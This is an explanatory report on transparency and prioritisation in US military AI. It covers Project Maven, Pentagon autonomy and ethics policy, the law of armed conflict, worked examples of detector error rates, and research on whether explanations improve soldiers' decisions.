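# Transparency and prioritisation in military AI development: why they matter and what obstructs them

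## What do transparency and prioritisation mean in military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from drafting letters to steering weapons. Most of the public evidence about it comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration also calls the Department of War) defines AI as any machine that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the department had 378 AI "use cases" in February 2026. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) cites a reported figure of more than 800 unclassified projects in 2023. Outsiders cannot reconcile the two numbers because the inventories are secret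 and a project may not be the same thing as a use case.

Transparency is the degree to which a given audience can learn what a system can do, where it fails and how it reaches its outputs. Prioritisation is the choice of which AI projects get money, staff, data and leaders' attention first. A lack of transparency affects prioritisation whenever officials must choose between projects without being able to see how well they perform.

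### Office tools, decision support and autonomous weapons

The most ordinary military AI does office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal, offers staff AI models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Cameron Stanley*, ExecutiveGov's September 2026 report on the Pentagon's AI chief. Software that helps with recruitment is in the same group. Marijan (2025) observes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that the main demands on such tools are fairness, privacy and compliance with employment law.

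A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as possible targets, and a person decides. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone footage, because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, then built the Maven Smart System, the software that most people now mean by "Maven".

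Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar and infrared readings, intelligence reports, phone locations and social media analysis. Computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images search the images for objects of military interest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, users then see yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target.

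A person is then supposed to take over. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The Pentagon gives a similar assurance about its AI in general. Both have a stake in the matter, and neither assurance covers how long the person looks at the evidence before approving a target.

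Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. During the war with Iran, which took place between those months, a senior official said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure measures output and doesn't show how many of the targets the operators had identified correctly.

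Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2023). In a supervised version, operators can watch the weapon and halt an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

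The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but this requirement is weaker than it sounds. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Nobody has to approve each shot, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note. The directive also contains a small transparency rule, which requires the weapon's controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators".

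These categories describe uses better than products. Maven began as image analysis, became a targeting system and is now spreading into logistics, force readiness and budget data. It could also move towards autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is already itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that, rules written for drones and missiles would apply to software like Maven. The official position may change anyway, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, ordered an update of Directive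 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that.

### Transparency of what, and to whom?

The transparency of a military AI system depends on what is revealed and to whom. An armed force can reveal a system's capability (what it detects, and how often it is right), its limits (the weather, terrain or decoys that defeat it) or its decision process (how it gets from an image to a box on the screen). It can reveal any of these while withholding the rest, and can reveal them only to some people. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which is what a military's own people can know about a system, from external transparency towards other governments and the public. Militaries commit much more readily to internal transparency.

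Take a tool that marks possible missile launchers in drone video.

| Audience | What it needs to know about the tool | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to trust this mark, now: the image behind it, the tool's confidence, the conditions in which it errs | Source code, contract terms |
| Commander | How often it misses launchers or marks other vehicles in this terrain, and when to stop using it | The reasoning behind each mark |
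| Tester and military lawyer | Training data, software version, full test results including failures, records of use | Very little |
| Legislature | Cost, test results, where units use it, serious errors | Live operational data |
| Public | That the tool exists, which rules govern it, who answers for mistakes, what harm it has done to civilians | Exact weaknesses, sensor details |
| Other states | Whether a person approves attacks, and what keeps an error from starting a clash | Technical design |

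The tool's limits are the hardest information to share. If the tool fails in snow, operators need to be told or they may trust it then, but an enemy who finds out will wait for snow to attack.

### Explainability, traceability and disclosure

People often use "transparent" for three properties that can come apart.

A system is explainable if its individual outputs can be accounted for in terms a person can use. This is difficult with modern image recognition. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) note in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that Project Maven used convolutional neural networks. Such a network turns pixels into a label through a very large number of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason like "it has a launch tube". One workaround is to train a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network's outputs. A person can read the tree, but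 it only approximates the network and may give a reason that played no part in the original calculation.

An explanation describes an output that already exists, so an investigator with weeks to work can use it. An operator with seconds to act needs a real-time view of what the system is doing, which Marijan, drawing on the US National Academies, calls display transparency.

Traceability means keeping records of data, design, tests and use from which someone can reconstruct a decision. For example, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon teams that use AI to write or test software have had to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used since September 2026. Similar records for a targeting tool would let an investigator establish which version was running on the day of a strike and what data had shaped it, but not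 why the tool mistook a bus for a launcher.

Some officers think records are enough. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who is sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He wants to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" does. Nathan Gabriel Wood, whose work Marijan discusses, holds that commanders can use a system ethically and legally if they know when it will function correctly and when it won't. Marijan replies that accountability after the event requires more. If a strike kills the wrong people, an investigator needs some explanation of the system's output to work out whether the machine malfunctioned or the human chose badly. Both can be right, because an investigator may need to know more about a system than a commander does.

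Disclosure is the release of information to people outside the organisation that holds it. The information need not be technical. For example, the Pentagon has not published the targeting doctrine of April 2026, although it is unclassified. The newest public version dates from 2018.

A classified tool can show its operator which features led it to mark a vehicle, even if the public does not know the tool exists. Conversely, a developer can publish a neural network's code, training data and test scores and still be unable to say why the network produced a particular output.

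### The Pentagon's principles and tenets

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months on them. They apply to office software as well as to weapons. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives them as follows:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
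- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: "relevant personnel" must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods", including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
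- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The "traceable" principle bears most directly on transparency, and it requires both records and people who understand the technology. The board had proposed that these people be "technical experts", and the Pentagon widened this to "relevant personnel". According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, the general then in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre presented this change as going further than the board. It does, but only within the Pentagon, since "personnel" does not naturally include legislators or journalists. The principle also leaves open who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate. The list has no separate principle of explainability. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University,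 recommended that the Pentagon borrow definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability from NIST, the civilian standards agency.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice, under the name Responsible AI. The memorandum, by the Department of Defense (2021), lists:

1. Governance: structures for oversight and accountability, across the department and within each part of it.
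2. Warfighter trust: training, plus a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and policies for managing risk throughout the buying and use of a system.
4. Requirements validation: writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements that a system must meet.
5. Ecosystem: cooperation with industry, universities and allies.
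6. Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who know the subject.

A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of work. All of this is policy, not law. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She added that it ranked below a department instruction. Project teams can fall short of the memo without breaking a statute, and GAO found in October 2026 that some had fallen short. A new secretary can also change what the memo means, as the January 2026 AI strategy, which puts speed first, has begun to do.

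Directive 3000.09 is more formal, but it too is policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA, the annual law that sets defence policy) for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change and give reasons. The next year's act requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. That report does not have to cover decision-support systems unless the Pentagon classes them as such weapons.

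Four bodies do most of the checking. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's AI policy and adoption, including Responsible AI. Its head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports one level lower, to the under secretary for research and engineering. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered that oversight of Maven move to the CDAO, so the office that promotes AI also oversees the most prominent example of it. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) oversees realistic testing of major weapons and had a seat on the working council that the 2021 memorandum set up. GAO audits the Pentagon from outside, often at Congress's request. For example, a Senate report on the 2025 defence bill called for its review of Responsible AI. The congressional committees hold the strongest powers. The armed services committees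 write the NDAA, and the appropriations committees write the funding bills.

### Who decides what comes first?

Several people and bodies share the decision about which Pentagon AI projects take priority. The defence secretary sets the direction. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes, for instance, a memorandum of 30 September 2026 in which Pete Hegseth told a small office for unmanned systems to recommend how to shift investment towards autonomy. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments keep most of the procurement money and can act quickly or slowly on what the secretary wants. The CDAO chooses which tools to spread across the Pentagon. Congress can fund or underfund a project, or create one that nobody in the Pentagon requested.

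All of these bodies have handled Maven. In 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported an official's complaint that Congress was holding up the project's transfer to new managers. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a long-term programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also made the Army responsible for future contracting with Palantir. Because a programme of record no longer has to compete each year as an experiment, granting this status is one of the most consequential kinds of prioritisation decision the Pentagon makes.

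The people in this chain need to know how well projects work to rank them properly, but the published figures they see are mostly about speed and scale. Tom's Hardware reports a senior official's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, a system that is 99% accurate would make 10 wrong recommendations an hour and one that is 90% accurate would make 100, so the two would deserve very different priority despite having the same published figure.

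The Army has already made the mistake of prioritising a project before knowing whether it would work. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2018 it gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets combining augmented reality with AI. The partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army later transferred the contract to another company, Anduril.

Prioritisation should consider more than performance, since an urgent threat can justify backing a mediocre tool over an excellent one that solves a minor problem. Openness also can't change the fact that a new project has no record until somebody pays to build it and try it out. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, says that units using Maven in operations rework the process and improve it, so people do learn something from fielding a system early. How much they learn depends on whether anyone records the errors as carefully as the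 strikes, which requires its own staff and money.

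## Why should operators, commanders and overseers understand these systems?

People who want military AI to be understandable give four main reasons. Soldiers should rely on a system only as much as is warranted, the law of armed conflict requires informed decisions, someone has to answer for mistakes, and citizens should control what their armed forces do. Advocates often combine these arguments, but they are worth separating because they call for giving different information to different people, and only some of them require anyone to know how a system reaches its outputs.

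### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation at hand justifies. The argument for it is that a decision-support system helps only if its users accept its correct outputs and reject its mistakes. How often it makes mistakes depends on the situation, and users can't see this on the screen, so someone has to tell them when the system errs and how often.

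Results can differ drastically between situations even when the software performs exactly as advertised. Suppose a detector catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. An army runs it on 10,000 objects in a quiet area, where 100 are targets, and on 10,000 in a busy area, where 2,000 are.

| | Quiet area | Busy area |
|---|---|---|
| Targets among 10,000 objects | 100 | 2,000 |
| Targets flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
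| Other objects flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Total flags | 590 | 2,300 |
| Share of flags that are real targets | 16% | 83% |
| Targets missed | 5 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

In the quiet area, 9,900 objects are not targets, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. That makes 495 false alarms, compared with 95 correct flags. In general, if a share p of the objects are targets (the base rate), the chance that a flagged object is a target is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

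Overall accuracy is 95% in both areas. A commander who knows only that figure can't tell whether about five in six flags are right or only about one in six. Even a useless program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in the quiet area, since it would be wrong only about the 100 targets. For nine in ten flags to be right there, developers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5% to about 0.1%.

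To decide how far to rely on a flag, the commander needs the detector's two error rates, measured in conditions like the present ones, and a rough estimate of the base rate. The base rate has to come from other intelligence rather than the software, and it changes whenever the enemy moves. A unit that has learned to trust the flags in the busy area will trust them far too much if it redeploys to the quiet one. The same calculation matters to officials who choose between projects, because a detector worth buying for a war against a large army may be nearly worthless for finding a few launchers in a populated region.

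Error rates also change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have charged, through the Geneva Conventions, with protecting people in armed conflict. In its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other doesn't expect. Errors can also pass from one tool to the next. If a detector feeds a program that ranks targets, and that program feeds another that proposes weapons, a false detection can reach the commander looking like a fully prepared target.

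People who know the error rates may still not act on them. According to the ICRC, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, is especially strong under stress. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international panel that the Dutch government launched in 2023, describes commanders who accept a recommendation without further inquiry and gradually lose the ability to make the same judgment unaided. Time also limits how much people can check. At 30 seconds per flag, checking the 590 flags from the quiet area takes nearly five hours. Experiments have tested whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes, and the results don't justify assuming that they do.

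The argument from calibrated trust is sound, but calibrated trust requires less understanding than the argument's supporters sometimes suppose. Users need error rates, the conditions in which testers measured them, and warnings about known weaknesses. They could have all of this without knowing how a neural network turned pixels into a label.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, not on machines. A person who plans or approves an attack must judge whether it is lawful and, as the ICRC stresses, can't hand that judgment to software. If the judgment depends on a system's output, the person needs to understand the system well enough to assess how reliable that output is.

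Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have done neither. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack still bind every state as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

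Distinction means that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and must never deliberately target civilians. The law also prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. To apply these rules, the user of a detector has to know what it flags as a target (only missile launchers, for example, or any long vehicle with a hot engine) and how often it is wrong in the surroundings where it is used. In the quiet area, an object flagged without other evidence has an 84% chance of not being a target, so an attack based on the flag alone would be very hard to defend. The busy area is harder to judge, because about one flag in six is still false and the law sets no percentage for how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

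Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can now supply estimates for both sides of this comparison. The ICRC reports that some states already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill or injure, and that commanders treat the result as one source among several. A commander can't weigh such a figure without knowing what went into it, for example whether it includes families who moved into the building last week. The age of the data also matters because of anchoring, which GC REAIM warns about, in which an early casualty estimate continues to shape people's judgment after newer data have contradicted it. On the other side of the comparison, the military advantage of destroying a suspected launcher is smaller if the object is probably a lorry.

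The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. A user can't choose sensible precautions without knowing the system's weaknesses. Someone who knows that a detector confuses buses with launchers can ask for a second image before approving a strike on a road. Without that knowledge, they may approve the strike on the output alone and become what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp". The word "feasible" is open to interpretation, and an armed force that buys a tool to strike faster has helped to create the shortage of time that makes checking seem unfeasible.

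The duty to take precautions can also be a reason to use AI. The ICRC suggests tools that track where civilians are, recognise protective emblems or help planners choose a less destructive weapon. However, GC REAIM finds little empirical evidence that AI target identification has spared civilians so far.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine, before it reaches the battlefield, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers therefore need to know more about a system than anyone who later operates it, including its intended uses, its test results and the conditions in which it fails. The ICRC wants these reviews to cover decision-support software too, whenever it affects the use of weapons, enables cyber operations or plays a part in detention. GC REAIM recommends further legal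 audits once a system is in service and another check after every significant update, since the updated software may differ from the version that lawyers approved.

The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Neither the Article nor the American policy requires a government to publish its findings, so outsiders usually can't tell how much the reviewers knew.

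The ICRC goes further than the text of the existing rules. It argues that if an autonomous weapon is so opaque that its user can't understand, predict or explain its output, the user doesn't control its effects and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban such weapons.

It is debatable whether opacity leads to loss of control. Existing law requires that a user be able to direct the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects. To do that, the user must be able to predict the weapon's behaviour, but a person might predict it very well without being able to explain it. It is unclear whether the ICRC's proposed ban would cover this case, because it applies to "unpredictable" weapons but describes them as ones that a user can't "understand, explain or predict". GC REAIM more cautiously treats the user's ability to comply with the law as decisive, without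 specifying how much understanding that takes. Marijan observes that commanders have no clear guidelines on this either.

States have not made the ICRC's proposal law. In Geneva in November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, and the parties decide by consensus.

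The legal argument therefore establishes a duty to know a good deal about how a system behaves, but not yet a duty to know why it behaves that way.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Doctors prescribe some drugs based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work. By the same reasoning, an armed force could test a system thoroughly, use it where it proves reliable and do without explanations. Wood (2024), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most careful case for something like this view. *Explainable AI in the military domain* argues that explanations are valuable mainly to the people who design a system and find its faults, and much less to the people who use it in combat.

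He starts with autonomous weapons that raise no problem. The usual definition includes missiles that home in on radar emissions and ship-defence guns that react to an object's speed and heading. Most contain no AI, so there is none to explain. Some other systems are opaque but unlikely to hit the wrong target. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an American research competition, AI pilots outperformed humans in several respects. Nobody can fully trace their decisions, but they are unlikely to attack a civilian by mistake in a dogfight between fighter jets.

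Some opaque weapons could make serious mistakes. If one operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. An explanation given in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

Wood argues that explanations can do harm even when a person supervises the weapon. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Heat maps show which parts of a dog photograph an image classifier relied on, and the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look very similar. A supervisor who saw only the husky map might find it convincing. Richer explanations would show more of the system's reasoning, but they take longer to read than combat allows and may require training in computer science.

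Explanations could also mislead the institution. Commanders may conclude that anyone with general training can operate a system that explains itself, and may treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. Wood thinks an opaque system needs a dedicated handler instead, as a military assault dog does. The handler can't inspect the dog's mind, but knows from long training together when it will obey and when it might not. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do but be worse at predicting what that particular dog will do.

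In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Wood, who uses the case as a warning, blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. He doubts that explainable software would have addressed any of these.

Wood says that predictability may be enough for simple weapons, but for opaque ones he requires both extensive testing and a handler who knows the particular system. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, that they set their systems to avoid false targets even if this means missing real ones, and that the systems don't go on learning in the field. His position is therefore much more qualified than the claim that a system can be used because it passed its tests.

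Critics can reply that a test measures reliability only under the conditions of the test, which an enemy has every reason to change. Wood could answer that a good handler notices unfamiliar conditions and holds the system back. This works for a dog, which stays the same animal from week to week. But an update can replace a detector's network overnight without changing how the screen looks, leaving the handler with experience of a different system. Wood also wants handlers for individual systems or small groups of linked ones, which is hard to reconcile with Maven's more than 100,000 users.

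The reply refutes the case for relying on old test results. It is a weaker argument for explanations, because when conditions change, people need a warning that the system has left its tested range, followed by new tests.

Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 flawless tests, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flawless tests, all in conditions that resemble combat. Operators can't make up for too little testing with experience, because most of them will never see the error before it has serious consequences.

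Knowing how the system works can help here. Suppose engineers discover that a detector recognises launchers partly by the tyre tracks around them in the training photographs. They can then predict false alarms on farmland before any occur. But engineers and testers are the ones who use this discovery, and Wood already accepts that explanations help them. The operator needs only to be told not to rely on the detector near farm tracks.

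The critics' arguments about changed conditions and rare errors refute the crude position but only partly answer Wood. They show that someone must look inside the system and keep testing it, but not that the operator must receive an explanation with every flag. The critics' remaining reply is that an armed force must be able to assign responsibility after the system has failed.

### Responsibility after an error

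The argument from responsibility starts from the premise that somebody should answer for an attack that kills the wrong people. Whether it is fair to blame a particular person depends on what that person knew or should have known. Investigators can find this out only if they can reconstruct what the system did and what its users had learned about it beforehand. These premises hold better for some parties than for others.

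GC REAIM points out that a state is responsible under international law for what its forces do, with or without AI. The state can therefore owe compensation even if nobody understood the software. But in a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove the accused's state of mind, and an operator who could not have known that a tool mistakes buses for launchers probably did not intend to attack a bus.

Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. GC REAIM rejects extending this doctrine to machines, because the doctrine rests on one person's authority over another. International law does not make companies directly liable. After an incident, everyone involved could have an excuse: the operator trusted the tests, the testers never saw conditions like these, and the company delivered what the contract specified.

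Wood has a partial answer. He thinks it reasonable to hold a dog's handler responsible for the dog's mistakes even though nobody can read the dog's mind, and an armed force could hold an AI system's handler responsible in the same way. This would establish who is responsible, but it is fair only if the handler had a real chance to foresee the mistake, and punishing the handler does little to prevent the next mistake if the cause remains unknown.

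If ignorance is an excuse, an armed force also has an incentive to tell its officers little, because doing so protects them. A duty to inform them beforehand removes the excuse, which is a stronger reason for informing commanders than the hope that they will always use the information well. GC REAIM comes close to stating such a duty when it says that responsibility requires "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of the facts and consequences.

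Investigators need records most. On the *Vincennes*, the combat system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported it descending. Investigators could use the recording to separate what the equipment had measured from what people believed, without any explanation of the software. For AI systems, GC REAIM recommends a system for reporting incidents and audit trails that cover the model's settings, its training and validation data, software patches, outputs and the points at which people intervened.

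With an exact copy of the model and the original image, investigators can digitally remove the roof rack from the bus, run the image again and see whether the label "launcher" disappears. If it does, and if testers had reported the same confusion months earlier, investigators have reason to suspect whoever fielded the tool without a warning, rather than the operator. The operator didn't need this explanation at the time of the strike, but investigators can produce it only if someone kept the model and the image. Knowing that the model had a 1% error rate in testing wouldn't explain why it mislabelled this particular bus.

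An article in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, cites military doctrine that requires leaders to be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. The article argues that commanders can't fully meet this requirement if they can't explain an AI system's conclusion.

This is probably too much to ask. Commanders already act on the word of analysts and informants whose minds they can't inspect, and they justify doing so by citing a good record and other evidence that agrees. They could defend their use of a detector in the same way. The one real difference is that a commander can question an analyst about a doubtful report and ask what would change the analyst's mind, but can't do anything comparable with most detectors. The less a commander can question a source, the more independent evidence the decision needs.

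### Democratic control

Democratic control depends on people who will never use these systems. Armed forces act in the name of citizens and spend their money. Citizens and their representatives can authorise, limit or stop only what they know about, so they need to know which systems their forces use, for what purposes and with what results.

Investigative journalists drew public attention to the AI tools that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, and the Israeli government has released little information about how those tools function, according to Marijan. Without this information, voters can't judge whether the tools made the war more or less dangerous for civilians.

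The settings of AI that selects targets contain decisions about whom to put at risk. This is an important difference from the weapons that democracies have always kept secret, which a sceptic may cite as a precedent. Few voters know how quiet their navy's submarines are, for example, or think they are entitled to know. Suppose engineers change the detector's settings so that it catches 80% of targets instead of 95% and wrongly flags 0.5% of other objects instead of 5%. In the quiet area it now produces about 130 flags, of which 80 are real. The number of false flags falls by about 445, but the detector misses 20 targets instead of 5, and some of those targets may kill the army's own soldiers.

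The choice of setting is a political question that engineers cannot settle, because it depends on how much danger a country will accept for its soldiers to protect foreign civilians. Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will choose the cautious setting. Many may, but legislators exist partly to check such assumptions, and to check this one they need to know the setting and its error rates.

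Overseers don't need to know how the network works, and the public doesn't need the exact figures, which an enemy could exploit. A committee with security clearance could receive them in private. In principle, this makes democratic oversight easier to achieve than it first appears. In practice, the committee depends on the armed force to tell it what to ask about, and the systems are hard to interpret even for people with full access. The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box". The argument for democratic oversight also won't persuade governments that don't accept democratic control, so it can't serve as a basis for rules between states.

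In a democracy, how well overseers understand these systems directly affects which projects get money. A legislature that sees only how many potential targets each version of the detector finds will probably prefer the loose setting, because 590 flags look more impressive than 130.

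## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

Explanations have improved people's decisions in several military experiments, most clearly in one where the software went wrong because it lacked information that its users had. Other research has found that explanations make people more willing to follow advice even when it is wrong. Training and standing orders may matter as much as explanations, but the evidence about them is less controlled.

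### How to tell whether an explanation has helped

In many experiments on AI advice, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The cases where the person and the AI disagree are informative because researchers can count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on interfaces for drone security, uses both measures.

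The two are worth keeping apart because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose a person who classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile is right 70% of the time, and an AI adviser makes mistakes unrelated to the person's. When the AI correctly contradicts the person, the person switches 50% of the time. When it wrongly contradicts a correct answer, the person keeps that answer 80% of the time. Suppose explanations then make the AI more convincing whether it is right or wrong, so that the person switches to the AI's correct answer 75% of the time but keeps their own correct answer only 50% of the time.

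| Per 100 aircraft | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, no explanations | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| Correct final answers, with explanations | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| Correct answers abandoned, no explanations | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Correct answers abandoned, with explanations | 7.0 | 14.0 |

With the better AI, the person and the AI both judge 56 of the 100 aircraft correctly. The AI can correct the person on another 24 and mislead them on 14. The score without explanations is therefore 56 + (0.5 × 24) + (0.8 × 14) = 79.2.

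Explanations raise that score slightly, but they more than double the number of correct answers that the person abandons. In air defence, the person would sometimes change a correct "friendly" to "hostile". With the weaker AI, the same explanations leave the person marginally worse off than with no AI. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes if they measure only trust, or only how often people accept advice.

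### Soldiers who distrust AI

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest recent military test of explanations. It rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced it and led to what the article calls more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations.

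This is good evidence that explanations change what soldiers do, but weaker evidence that they improve targeting, because reducing soldiers' aversion to AI recommendations helps only if those recommendations should be followed. Someone who hesitates to approve a strike among civilians on an AI system's recommendation may be showing sound legal judgment. An explanation that removes this hesitation could lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on whether the system was right.

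The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* also casts doubt on the idea that people defer to machines by default. It put participants in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to use lethal force, and recorded what they did rather than asking for their opinions. Most researchers in the field assume that people will at least consider an AI's data, but the results suggest that they may not always do so.

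Trust also depends on factors that an on-screen explanation would not cover. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions, varying the features of the systems he described. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when a person kept some control over it and when it was subject to oversight, particularly international oversight. The systems were hypothetical, and officers who express caution in a survey may behave differently in a crisis.

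### The Army's model of agent transparency

Long before the current systems, the US Army Research Laboratory worked out what a machine should show the person supervising it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, were concerned with "agents", meaning software that proposes or carries out actions, such as planning routes for robots. They adapted a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides awareness of a situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. Their model has three levels of information:

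1. What the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Why it is doing this: its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

An agent might plan to send a supply robot along a northern road. At the first level, the operator sees the route. At the second, the operator also learns that the agent chose it because the southern road passes a minefield. At the third, the operator learns that the robot should arrive in 40 minutes, with an 80% chance of success, but that the latest picture of a bridge on the way is two days old.

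Chen and colleagues did not think every operator needs all three. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. This leaves out the reasoning, the part Wood considers least useful in combat.

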